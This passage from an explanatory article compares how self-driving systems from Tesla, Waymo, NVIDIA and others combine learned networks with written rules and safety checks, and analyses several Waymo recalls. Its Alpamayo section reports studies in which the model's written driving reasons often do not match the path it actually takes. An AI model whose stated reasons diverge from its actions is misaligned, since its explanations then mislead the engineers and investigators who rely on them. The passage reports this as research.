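In the February talk, the simulator recreated a scene with a pedestrian and a dog but left out a stop sign. Elluswamy acknowledged the omission and said the sign was not the important detail in that test. He was right about the test, but a simulator that omits stop signs is poorly suited to testing whether a car obeys them. He gives no figures in his talks for how often the simulator drops or adds such details.

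Tesla also uses the simulator for reinforcement learning. When an audience member asked where the penalties for collisions come from, Elluswamy said Tesla can use either a model or "explicit collision checks". Written rules in the training reward can therefore influence how Tesla's cars drive, even if no such rules remain in the software on the car.

### Version 15 and Reality View

In April 2026, Musk wrote that version 15 "will be the large model" (Teslarati, 2026). He told investors the same month that it was a complete overhaul of the software architecture, according to Pulse Nigeria's *Tesla unveils car that looks like a video game* (2026). Tesla began sending it to early testers on 21 November. The release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), describe an upgraded vision encoder trained on millions of internet videos. Tesla claims a 25-fold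 improvement in the rate of critical interventions but gave no starting figure, as Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*.

The most visible change is Reality View, a moving picture of the car and its surroundings as if seen from a drone. Musk's posts suggest that it is not a direct view of the car's internal world model, although it looks like one.

Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15's 'Reality View' has one complaint* (2026) describes the design. The vision encoder turns camera images into features, which are lists of numbers describing the scene. A model with about 3 billion parameters uses these features to drive, and a separate image generator with about 1 billion parameters uses them to draw the picture. The generator adds random noise to its previous image, then removes noise to produce the current view. It makes eight images at a time, at 36 a second,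 so each batch covers about 0.22 seconds.

Musk also wrote that Tesla has a nearly pixel-perfect world model for producing synthetic data, and that a much smaller version runs in the car. This smaller version, the only "world model" that Musk has said runs in the car, seems to draw the display. DonanımHaber's *Tesla, otomobillerinde 1 milyar parametreli yapay zeka modeli çalıştırıyor* identifies it as the generator behind Reality View, which fits Musk's technical description. Teslarati's *Tesla's Unsupervised FSD future likely to bring Starlink to every model* instead interprets it as a compact model that predicts what happens next. That would be an important disclosure if the driving model used those predictions.

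The picture also lags by around one second, according to TechRadar's *Tesla drivers hail new 'Reality Mode' update*, though Teslarati's reviewer thought the lag was shorter. Tesla's driving network issues 36 commands a second, so it can't be waiting for the display.

Reality View provides some evidence about the shared features. If the generator draws a real kerb in the right place on an unfamiliar street, the information probably came from the features. This is similar to using a probe, but a generator with a billion parameters has learned what streets usually look like and can fill gaps with plausible detail. Autotypos' *Tesla FSD v15* reports unclear lettering on signs and surfaces that seem to change texture. How clearly a speed limit is drawn on the screen doesn't show whether the driving model read the sign correctly.

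The generator uses its previous image, which makes it especially hard to judge what the driving model has kept in memory. Suppose a cyclist passes behind a van and Reality View still shows the cyclist from above. The driving model might have kept a record of the cyclist, or the generator might have carried the cyclist over from its last image. If the cyclist vanishes from the screen, the driving model could still have a record that the generator doesn't use.

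Drivers may find the display harder to interpret than the simpler graphics it replaced. Jalopnik's *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View'* (2026) describes owners who were unsure which objects the car had detected. One owner celebrated that version 15 could detect chain-link fences and power lines, but could only know that they had appeared on the screen.

### Written logic in version 15

Some features in the release notes look like ordinary code. Version 15 can slow the car when it detects a speed camera. The driver can cancel this by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster driving profile. If the driver cancels twice at the same camera, the car saves the location and no longer slows there. The driver can delete saved cameras from a menu.

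A network probably detects the camera and may also control how gently the car slows down. But counting to two, storing a place and checking a list are easy to code in a few lines and would be strange to teach a driving network by example. This suggests a written rule that, roughly, slows the car if there is a camera ahead and its location is not on the saved list.

The rule could act through the network instead of controlling the brakes directly. In June, Elluswamy said that the network can take "custom prompts" as input, so written code might look up the location and send the network a request to slow down. The network would then set the exact speed.

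How Tesla implemented Bike Rack Mode is also unclear. When a driver turns it on, the car pulls over near its destination and does not reverse. Written code might block reverse gear, which would be a hard limit. Tesla might instead have trained the network to avoid reversing when it receives a signal that the mode is on, in which case the car could occasionally reverse anyway. Testing the mode many times at a destination where reversing would be the easiest way to park would help show which method Tesla used.

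Navigation is only partly learned in the first version 15 release. A model trained on the routes of other Teslas handles the start and end of a trip, and Tesla plans to extend it to the whole route. Some other program presumably still plans the middle of the route.

Changes to a learned driver can also have unintended effects. The reviewer in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) makes the same left turn every day and reported that the new version first swung slightly to the right, which earlier versions had never done. One odd turn proves little, but retraining can cause this kind of side effect, which would be surprising after a change to a list of speed cameras.

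### Placing both systems in the four senses

| Meaning of "world model" | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Scene record in the car | Stated: objects and road features, from sensor data combined over time | Inferred: the network receives past video and can output a 3D scene |
| Traffic forecast in the car | Stated: the decoder predicts other road users' behaviour | Inferred: the network can output vehicles' future movement, but Tesla may detach this in the car |
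| Action-conditioned predictor used while driving | Unknown | Unknown |
| Simulator for training or testing | Stated | Stated |

The main uncertainty about Waymo's scene record is how long a hidden road user stays in it. The company's 2021 example of a car behind a truck shows that its software could keep a hidden road user in the record at that time, but Waymo has since replaced much of that software. For Tesla, the inference is strongest for information the network needs often, such as who arrived first at a stop sign, and weaker for a cyclist who disappears behind a van.

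Both companies have large simulators that predict how a scene will respond to the car's actions, but neither has said that its cars use such a predictor on the road. Their disclosures do not support the claim that Tesla has a world model and Waymo has rules, or the reverse.

### How alike are they?

Lee argues that the two systems are more alike than their supporters think. Tesla fans often describe Waymo's software as a collection of hand-written rules. That description was badly out of date by December 2025. Waymo trains its main driving network end to end, and Anguelov points out that a system trained this way can still have separate modules. Lee suspects that Tesla plays down the modular parts of its own system for marketing reasons. Version 15 gives this view some support because it has a shared encoder, a separate image generator and a navigation system that is still only partly learned.

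He is less convincing when he claims that Waymo's system would closely resemble Tesla's if it had no sensor fusion encoder. That encoder handles the lidar and radar data and produces the list of objects. Without it, the car would depend on cameras and on a vision-language model that Waymo considers too slow for real-time control, and would lose information that the validation layer may need.

Lee discusses in Understanding AI how Waymo can test its modules separately, but doesn't mention the onboard validation layer, which is the clearest difference in what the two companies have disclosed. The nearest equivalent in Elluswamy's talks is a pair of chips in every Tesla that each run a copy of the networks and cross-check each other. This protects against a hardware failure, but two copies that receive the same images will probably make the same driving mistake. UA.News' *Musk says Tesla will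 not install AI5 chip in cars*, citing Electrek, reports that Reality View now uses part of the second chip and that Tesla has not explained whether either chip could bring the car to a safe stop alone.

In a customer's Tesla, the driver is supposed to catch the network's bad decisions. By June 2026, Tesla was also running robotaxis with nobody at the wheel in Austin, Houston and Dallas. Elluswamy's talks do not describe a separate onboard component that checks the path in the driver's place.

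## What other developers have disclosed

NVIDIA describes a second onboard system that checks its learned driver. The company supplies the Mercedes-Benz CLA's city-driving software, a Level 2 system that a human has to supervise. NVIDIA says an end-to-end network does the core driving, and a "parallel classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails.

### Two driving systems in one Mercedes

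NVIDIA says the safety stack has its own perception and planning. That would make it more independent than Waymo's validation layer, which seems to get some of its information from the network it checks. If the CLA's learned driver misses a stationary lorry, the safety stack's separate detector may still find it.

The two stacks can still fail together. Response.jp's *自動運転AI「Alpamayo」を体験、考えて走るAIの実力…GTC 2026* (2026) describes a ride in a CLA near San Jose, California. The car relied mainly on cameras and radar, with a single Orin chip and no high-definition map. Low sun could degrade the camera images for both stacks, and a chip failure could stop both.

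The car also has to choose between the stacks when they disagree. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the system's parts, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*. Huang said the evaluator lets the learned driver act when it rates the situation as safe for that driver, and otherwise switches to the classical stack. The classical stack is little help if the evaluator approves a bad plan, and the CLA will mostly drive like an older rule-based car if the evaluator is too strict.

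On the ride, the CLA stopped at red lights where parked vehicles blocked the view, then crept forward until it could check for cross traffic before turning right. The network may allow for cars it can't detect, or it may have copied human drivers who creep forward at such corners.

The planned Level 4 version of the Mercedes S-Class will also run both stacks in parallel, according to Soares (*Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*). Mercedes and NVIDIA extended their partnership on 16 October 2026 but announced no models or dates (Zurvas, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines*). The city-driving system was still awaiting approval in Germany that month. None of NVIDIA's European projects was yet a full commercial service on public roads (Potter, *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*).

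### A driver that writes down its reasons

NVIDIA also publishes Alpamayo, a family of driving models that anyone can download and test. These vision-language-action models take in images and text and produce text and a path. The latest large model, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters and came out in August 2026.

Most outside research is on two earlier 10-billion-parameter versions, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. By default, each receives 0.4 seconds of images from four cameras, four per camera, and the car's recent motion. A language model first writes a sentence that states a decision and its cause, for example that the car will move left because a stopped truck blocks the right side. A second network, the action expert, then generates a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds.

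These models keep almost no record of the scene. A cyclist who has been behind a van for half a second no longer appears in any of the images. The sentence also doesn't predict what would follow from different actions. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* says that Alpamayo builds on Cosmos, a family of "world foundation models", but here that name refers to where the language model came from.

The action expert starts with random numbers and turns them into a path, a method called flow matching. *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA's 2025 paper on the first version, gives the details. During training, the software mixes a human driver's action, a, with random noise, ε:

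aₜ = ta + (1 − t)ε

The network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action, which is a − ε. When driving, it starts from pure noise at t = 0 and takes ten steps:

aₜ₊₀.₁ = aₜ + 0.1v

Here v is the direction the network predicts from the images, the car's motion and the written reason. Suppose the right action is to brake at 2 metres per second squared, so a = −2, and the noise is 1. The right direction is then −2 − 1 = −3, and ten steps of −0.3 take the value from 1 to −2. The real network does this for the acceleration and curvature at all 64 points together.

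*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert can draw on the language model's internal activity for the images as well as for the sentence. Information about a pedestrian can therefore influence the path even if the sentence doesn't mention them. The sentence could also describe a stop while the path continues through the crosswalk.

### Does the stated reason steer the car?

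NVIDIA tried to make the two agree by using reinforcement learning. A written program compared the decision in the text with the path's speed and steering, and gave a reward only if both matched. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports the results for a small version with half a billion parameters:

| Training | Quality of reasoning (0 to 5) | Consistency of reasoning and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
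| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With a reward for good reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With a reward for consistency as well | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With a safety reward as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the quality of the explanations made them less consistent with the driving. Adding a consistency reward fixed this, but the score of 0.85 may be too high if NVIDIA measured consistency with the same program it used for the reward.

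Training a model to write reasons may also improve its driving. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for a version that produced only a path. NVIDIA also reports a 25% reduction in close encounters, but this was a fall from 4% to 3%, with a margin of error of 2 or 3 percentage points on each figure. It could easily be chance. (NVIDIA's fact sheet gives the reduction in close encounters as 35%, which is the paper's figure for leaving the road.)

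Better driving doesn't show that the path follows the stated reason. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this directly by editing the sentence and leaving the images unchanged. Any edit might disturb the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of rewording the sentence without changing its meaning:

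effect of meaning = shift after changing the meaning − shift after rewording

Blanking the cameras moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of 3.28 metres. Changing the meaning of the sentence moved the path 0.48 to 0.64 metres more than rewording it did, which is 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. For Alpamayo-R1, one kind of edit had about 15% of the effect of blanking the cameras, and the other two had around 3% or less.

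Deleting the reason from Alpamayo-1.5 changed the path only about as much as rewording it did. A wrong reason can therefore change the path for the worse, even though the model can produce much the same path without one.

Manalu and colleagues also checked scenes in which a model's text output described a planned move to the left or right. Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the described side in 71 of 155 scenes, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121. Both results are close to chance. AutoVLA, a research model that generates its reasoning and its path as one sequence, produced a matching path in 66 of 74 scenes from the same set of recordings.

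These figures probably make Alpamayo look worse than it is, because the test used only the end of the path. A car that moves left around a truck may be back in the middle of its lane a few seconds later, and if the road bends right, it may end up to the right of where it started. AutoVLA's output may also have included more full turns, which are easier to match to a path. Even so, someone who read only Alpamayo's sentence would learn almost nothing about which side the path would end on.

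In another test, the researchers erased from the images the object cited in the model's explanation. The new text never mentioned the erased object, so the text did depend on the images. But the path didn't always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text first described moving right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, the text described moving left because of another vehicle, but the path barely changed.

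Researchers at Stanford, NVIDIA and elsewhere reached a similar conclusion in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026). An annotator compared Alpamayo's explanations for 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The path often improved even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse. The researchers then trained a driving model with a separate network that penalised mismatches among the scene, the explanation and the path. The driving model responded 1.6 times as much as a leading model to artificially altered scenes, which suggests that training can strengthen the link between explanation and path.

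NVIDIA says developers can use the written reasons to diagnose whether a failure came from perception, reasoning or the choice of path, but the experiments show why that is risky. Although a written reason is a useful clue, an investigator would need to edit it and rerun the scene to find out whether it affected the path.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to cars on the road. According to NVIDIA's August 2026 fact sheet, the published models stay in the cloud and are used to train smaller networks, and the first production cars to use those networks are expected around late 2026 or early 2027. Yet one of the company's product pages says Alpamayo "is deployed" in its end-to-end stack. In October, NVIDIA announced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a 2-billion-parameter version designed to run in the car ten times a second. A smaller network's driving might match its stated reasons more or less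 closely than the larger model's does, so researchers would have to repeat the tests on the smaller network.

### Wayve's end-to-end driver

Wayve has built its business on the single-network approach. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, chief executive Alex Kendall agreed with a description of the system as sensor inputs, motion output and a "gigantic neural net in the middle", adding that this was true "at a very simple level". He said Wayve can't just add data and hope that errors disappear, so it needs an architecture that is both end-to-end and functionally safe.

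Functional safety means engineering a system to stay safe when parts of it fail. It usually involves monitors and backups, which could be hand-written code. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, refers to a "safety-by-design architecture", but it is unclear from that phrase whether a separate program can reject the network's path.

Wayve's GAIA simulators don't run in the car, so they don't show whether the driving network keeps a record of the scene or makes forecasts.

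Wayve's partners may add components of their own. A prototype that Nissan revealed in September 2025 combined Wayve's driving software with Nissan's Ground Truth Perception technology, according to GreenFleet's *Nissan to introduce AI driver assistance tech from Wayve*. A passenger in that prototype could not have attributed everything it did to Wayve's network. Nissan expects to deliver its first production model with the software in Japan in the 2027 fiscal year (Just Auto's *Nissan, Wayve agree to co-develop AI-based ProPilot*).

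Wayve, Nissan and Uber also planned to start a robotaxi pilot in Tokyo in late 2026. Wayve (2026) says Nissan is developing a car with "fully redundant systems" for the project. Backup hardware, such as Tesla's paired chips, doesn't correct a bad driving decision.

### Aurora's proposals and rules

Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, expects that any system described as purely end-to-end "isn't, or won't be, in practice", because its developers will need some way to make it follow the rules of the road.

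Aurora calls its method Verifiable AI. The method separates matters of judgement, such as how quickly to slow down after another driver cuts in, from clear legal requirements, which Aurora calls invariants. Aurora's *AI Alignment* describes the other half of the design, a "Proposer-Ranker", in which one part of the software proposes many possible behaviours and another ranks them.

The word "invariant" suggests a hard limit that removes illegal options before the ranking, though an invariant could be only a penalty in the ranker's scores.

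The rule also depends on correct information. Aurora explains that if a lorry mishandles a traffic light, engineers can check whether the software missed the signal, misread its colour, wrongly predicted what other drivers would do, or made a bad decision. Aurora's software therefore has a world model in two senses, since it both records the scene and forecasts traffic. A lorry could obey every invariant and still run a red light if the software had recorded the light as green.

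Aurora had published these explanations by October 2024, and the software may have changed since. In June 2026, the safety company Edge Case announced the results of a three-month audit of Aurora's safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Edge Case, which did the audit in partnership with Aurora, found the safety case well structured, actively maintained and largely in line with industry practice. An audit of a safety case does not measure how the lorries drive.

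Torc, another lorry developer, uses a similar mixture. It says its learned modules give the best driving performance, while hand-coded models and an arbitration step stop them from breaking basic rules. It concedes that writing those rules is slow, manual work.

### Mobileye, Zoox and Waabi

Mobileye has made the most formal case for combining separate components. In 2024, it argued that a network trained on human driving learns common behavior even when that behavior is wrong, such as rolling through stop signs. Mobileye instead combines several components in what it calls a compound AI system, and limits the system's plans with the safety-distance rules its researchers published in 2017.

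It also proposed combining a primary system with a guardian that checks its output and a fallback that replaces any output the guardian rejects. A single error by one of the three does no harm, because the other two compensate. If each is wrong once in 1,000 cases and their errors are unrelated, at least two will be wrong at the same time in about three cases per million. Fog that affects all three would make the actual rate much higher.

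Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has described a separate Collision Avoidance System that runs alongside its main driving software. The system uses different algorithms to look for obstacles near the planned path and can stop the vehicle.

Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving lorries, presents its driving software as an end-to-end system that engineers can still interpret and verify. Its researchers also published Copilot4D, an action-conditioned model that predicts future lidar scans for a given movement of the vehicle. The publication doesn't show that Waabi's lorries use such a model while driving.

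### What "world model" means in China

Chinese carmakers use "world" in the names of quite different systems. In April 2025, Huawei announced a driving system with two main parts. Its World Engine is a simulator that generates rare and difficult scenes in the cloud for training. Its World Action model drives the car, but the name doesn't show whether the network predicts the results of different actions.

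XPeng used the term "world foundation model" that same month for a driving network with 72 billion parameters. The network is too large to run in a car, so XPeng uses it to train smaller networks. In November 2025, XPeng introduced a driving system that no longer translates the scene into words before choosing an action. This is the opposite of Alpamayo's approach, and because the system produces no explanations, it avoids the problem of misleading ones.

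Li Auto's 2024 system paired a fast end-to-end network with a slower vision-language model that supplied advisory input, an arrangement similar to Waymo's. Li Auto used the term "world model" for a cloud simulator that combined reconstructed and generated scenes. Xiaomi's Auto World Model 2.0 is also a training simulator.

### The designs side by side

The table covers systems for which there is at least some account of both the driver and its checks. It uses the four senses of "world model" from earlier sections, and the last column lists the kind of evidence for each system.

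| System | What drives the vehicle | World model on board | Written rules or separate checks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayve | End-to-end network | Unclear; GAIA is a simulator outside the car | Functional-safety design, details unclear | Interviews and company statements |
| NVIDIA software in the Mercedes CLA | End-to-end network, with a classical stack as backup | Probably a scene record in the classical stack | Classical stack with its own perception and planning | Company statements and a press ride |
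| Released Alpamayo models | Language model and action expert | Only 0.4 seconds of images; no separate predictor | None within the model | Public weights and outside experiments |
| Aurora | Ranked proposals | Scene record and traffic forecast | Traffic-law invariants | Company posts from 2024 and a 2026 audit |
| Mobileye | Several learned and written components | Scene record | Safety-distance rules, guardian and fallback | Research papers and company statements |
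| Zoox | Main driving software with learned parts | Scene record and traffic forecast | Collision Avoidance System | Company statements |
| Waymo | Network trained end to end, with readable outputs | Scene record and traffic forecast; use of an action-conditioned predictor not disclosed | Validation layer; how often it rejects a path not disclosed | Company statements |
| Tesla | Single end-to-end network | Scene record inferred from its inputs and outputs | Some features look like written rules; company talks describe no separate path check | Company talks and release notes |

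## What recalls, crash investigations and test reports reveal

Companies choose what to disclose about how their software works, but US law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to send NHTSA a recall report describing the defect, how it was discovered and the remedy. Robotaxi companies usually fix recalled vehicles by sending them new software, so the vehicles rarely go to a workshop.

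Official records differ in how much they explain. A few describe the steps inside the software that led to the bad driving, as the NTSB's findings on the Uber crash in Tempe do. Many name only a deficiency that almost any design could have, such as failing to recognise roadworks. Crash reports and the notices that open investigations mostly record what the car did.

An incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 shows how little an outsider can infer about a car's software from its behaviour alone. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a driverless Waymo that came out of a side street to the right of a bus. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and students were getting off. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away past its left side. The software might have missed the stop arm, which was on the far side of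 the bus, or it might have had a rule that required the car to stop but not to wait. Waymo later gave a different explanation for a series of such incidents.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. According to the company, these features didn't cause the fault until an August 2025 software release changed how the car predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to get out of the way.

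Waymo gave no figures, but an invented example shows how a harmless feature can become dangerous without any change to its own code. Suppose the feature moves the car whenever the software predicts at least a 50% chance that a bus is about to drive into the car's space. For a bus that is unloading children, the old prediction method puts that chance at 20% and the car waits, but the new method puts it at 60% and the car moves. This could happen even if the new method were more accurate in traffic as a whole.

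| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo attributes to the fault |
| 25 September to 14 November | Waymo's cars receive 12 citations related to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule |
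| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches all 3,067 vehicles |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

None of these events led to a collision.

The car's world model, in the sense of a traffic forecast, was wrong about the bus, and the software gave that forecast priority over the duty to wait. Either a better forecast or a different priority would have kept the car still.

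Waymo's new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo also mentions other improvements around school buses, but doesn't say that it corrected the software's forecast of when a bus will move. If it didn't, the software may still misjudge this, which could matter with a public bus that has no stop arm.

The word "prioritize" in the report suggests that engineers wrote a ranking. But Waymo could instead have trained a network to make way for buses and then retrained it. The speed of the fix doesn't show which method Waymo used, since Gao and colleagues retrained part of openpilot's network in an hour.

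Thirumalai says Waymo's validation layer checks every proposed path against traffic laws. If the recalled cars already had that layer, it did not prevent them from passing stopped school buses. It may not have covered the school-bus law, or it may have relied on the same mistaken forecast.

### Violations before and after the fix

The August release can't explain every incident. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Atlanta's school district had recorded six cases since May. If the first was in May, it happened three months before the release.

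Other cases came after the fix. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, knew of 20 incidents that school year by 5 December, and that the 20th citation came after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* counts at least five violations after the update. Some of those may date from the 12 days when the fix was still reaching the fleet. However, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a car that passed a bus loading students in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the rollout had ended.

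In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fix worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus violations it is reviewing happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA also wants to identify what caused the later incidents.

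The fix may have been incomplete, because it works only if the software recognises the lights or the stop arm. Waymo gave an unusually clear account of one cause, but some violations may have had others. For example, a new ranking of priorities wouldn't prevent a violation like the one that followed incorrect information from a remote assistant.

### Flooded roads

The next recall reveals less. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. According to Waymo in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects such water. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather.

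The software had detected the water, so the failure occurred between detection and response. One possible cause is a cost function written by engineers. They may have assigned a high penalty to stopping on a fast road, because it can cause a rear-end collision, and the software may have continued because its estimate of the water's depth was uncertain. The limitation to "higher speed roadways" is consistent with this explanation.

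Imitation learning could produce the same behaviour. Recordings of human driving probably show many drivers slowing down for a puddle and driving through it, and very few stopping at a flood. A network trained on them would tend to slow down and continue. The car may also have had no way to forecast what deep water would do to it. Testers could learn more by varying the water depth and the speed limit separately, because a penalty for stopping on fast roads should have less effect on slow ones.

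Waymo's first remedy didn't change how the car responds to water, so it offers no further clues. The company used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. Keeping cars away from floods proved difficult. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

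### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026, according to the chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way.

Waymo says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, didn't recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a fault in choosing an action and the second is a fault in the scene record, but they can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 50 points to driving in a closed lane and 30 to passing close to a stopped vehicle. If the software estimates a 40% chance that the next lane is closed, the expected penalty for moving over is 0.4 × 50 = 20. That is less than 30, so the car drives between the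 cones. If better recognition raised the estimate to 90%, the expected penalty would be 45 and the car would stay in its lane. It would also stay there if the estimate remained at 40% but the closed-lane penalty doubled, because the expected penalty would be 40.

A planner that relies on a traffic forecast may also rate a closed lane as the safest choice, because the lane often has no traffic in it. This can happen even when the forecast is right about every moving vehicle.

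Waymo's remedy addressed both faults. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also improved how it keeps cars away from planned roadworks and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that enters a zone. Because Waymo made all these changes within a few weeks, better performance afterwards wouldn't show which fault had mattered most.

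The Phoenix incidents had already led Waymo to restrict freeway driving and improve its response to closures, but the Bay Area incidents followed a month later. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, a post about this recall, the vehicle-safety researcher Philip Koopman asks whether such failures are a downside of the switch to end-to-end learning.

Koopman's suggestion could be right, since retraining to correct one behaviour can disturb others. But the Phoenix cars missed signs at ramps, while the Bay Area cars drove between cones. A measure aimed at closed ramps could work perfectly and still not help with cones, whether the software was hand-written or learned. A fault would support the suggestion if it appeared only after retraining, in a situation the car used to handle well. The school-bus fault comes closer to that because it followed a change to the prediction method.

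### Closed lanes and California's freeway ban

Waymo resumed freeway service in June, but the problem returned in the autumn. Its cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to the filing cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The recall, 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles.

Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the recall report, which describes the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. This wording suggests a perception fault more strongly than the June report did, but a car could also fail to avoid a lane it had recognised as closed. Waymo updated its software on 6 November so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed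 with cones.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an imminent hazard because they kept entering zones where people were working. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) gives the DMV's dates for two incidents behind the decision: three Waymos entered a construction zone on 5 November, and another tried to get past police vehicles the next day. The recall report also describes three cars but dates their incident to 9 November, so there may have been two such groups. Waymo suspended freeway rides in every city the same day as the ban, though it kept testing with specialists at the wheel. The California ban will remain until the company shows the DMV that its corrections work.

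Several cars made the same mistake at the same place, as seven had in May. Cars running the same software tend to respond alike to the same cones, so each arriving car can repeat the error, whatever the architecture. To prevent this, the company has to warn the later cars, for instance through a shared map or remote staff.

The incident with the police illustrates a different problem. Officers were running a traffic break. In this manoeuvre, Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. The Waymo tried to pass and briefly used the shoulder. Its software may have failed to recognise the patrol cars as police, or it may have recognised them, correctly forecast their weaving, and found a gap. A forecast of where each vehicle will go doesn't include the officers' intention that everyone stay back, so the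 software needs a written rule or training examples to account for it.

### An officer hidden from view

Of the recalls, 26E087 most strongly suggests a memory problem. Waymo filed it on 19 November along with the closed-lane recall. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, it followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic. The Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to, but cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* gives a shorter account from Waymo that also mentions the blocked view, and reports that the company finished updating its cars on 6 November.

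A federal crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14977* (2026) probably describes the same crash. It happened in Austin in May while police were directing traffic. The Waymo stopped, waited for cross traffic to clear and drove into the intersection, where it collided at 8 mph with a car that an officer had directed forward. Nobody reported an injury. The recall indicates that the Waymo obeyed a hand signal and then stopped obeying it, but the crash report doesn't mention a signal to the Waymo or the blocked view. Someone who read only the crash report would probably conclude that the car didn't understand hand signals.

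The simplest explanation is that the software treated the command as valid only while it could detect the officer. A reactive policy would do this, but so would software that estimated the state of vehicles well but didn't store commands, or dropped them after a short time. A timer like the one Autoware's tracker applies to hidden objects could delete an officer's command.

The software may also have remembered the command and overridden it. A rule that lets the car go when an intersection looks clear could have outranked an old signal from someone no longer in view. The school-bus recall shows that Waymo's software can abandon a correct stop for this kind of reason. Testers could help distinguish these explanations by hiding an officer for different lengths of time. If the car always moved after the same delay, that would suggest a timer, but if it moved as soon as the road cleared, however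 long that took, a competing rule would be more likely.

The software can remember the command without an elaborate world model. It needs to store only one fact, that an officer has told this car to wait, and keep it until an officer waves the car on. Deciding when to stop waiting is harder, because the officer may have left and the car could block the intersection indefinitely. Engineers can set a time limit, but they then have to choose between moving too soon and waiting too long.

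### The Cruise dragging crash

Investigators explained an October 2023 crash involving Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in much more detail. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which worked with the engineering consultancy Exponent, and published their findings in January 2024.

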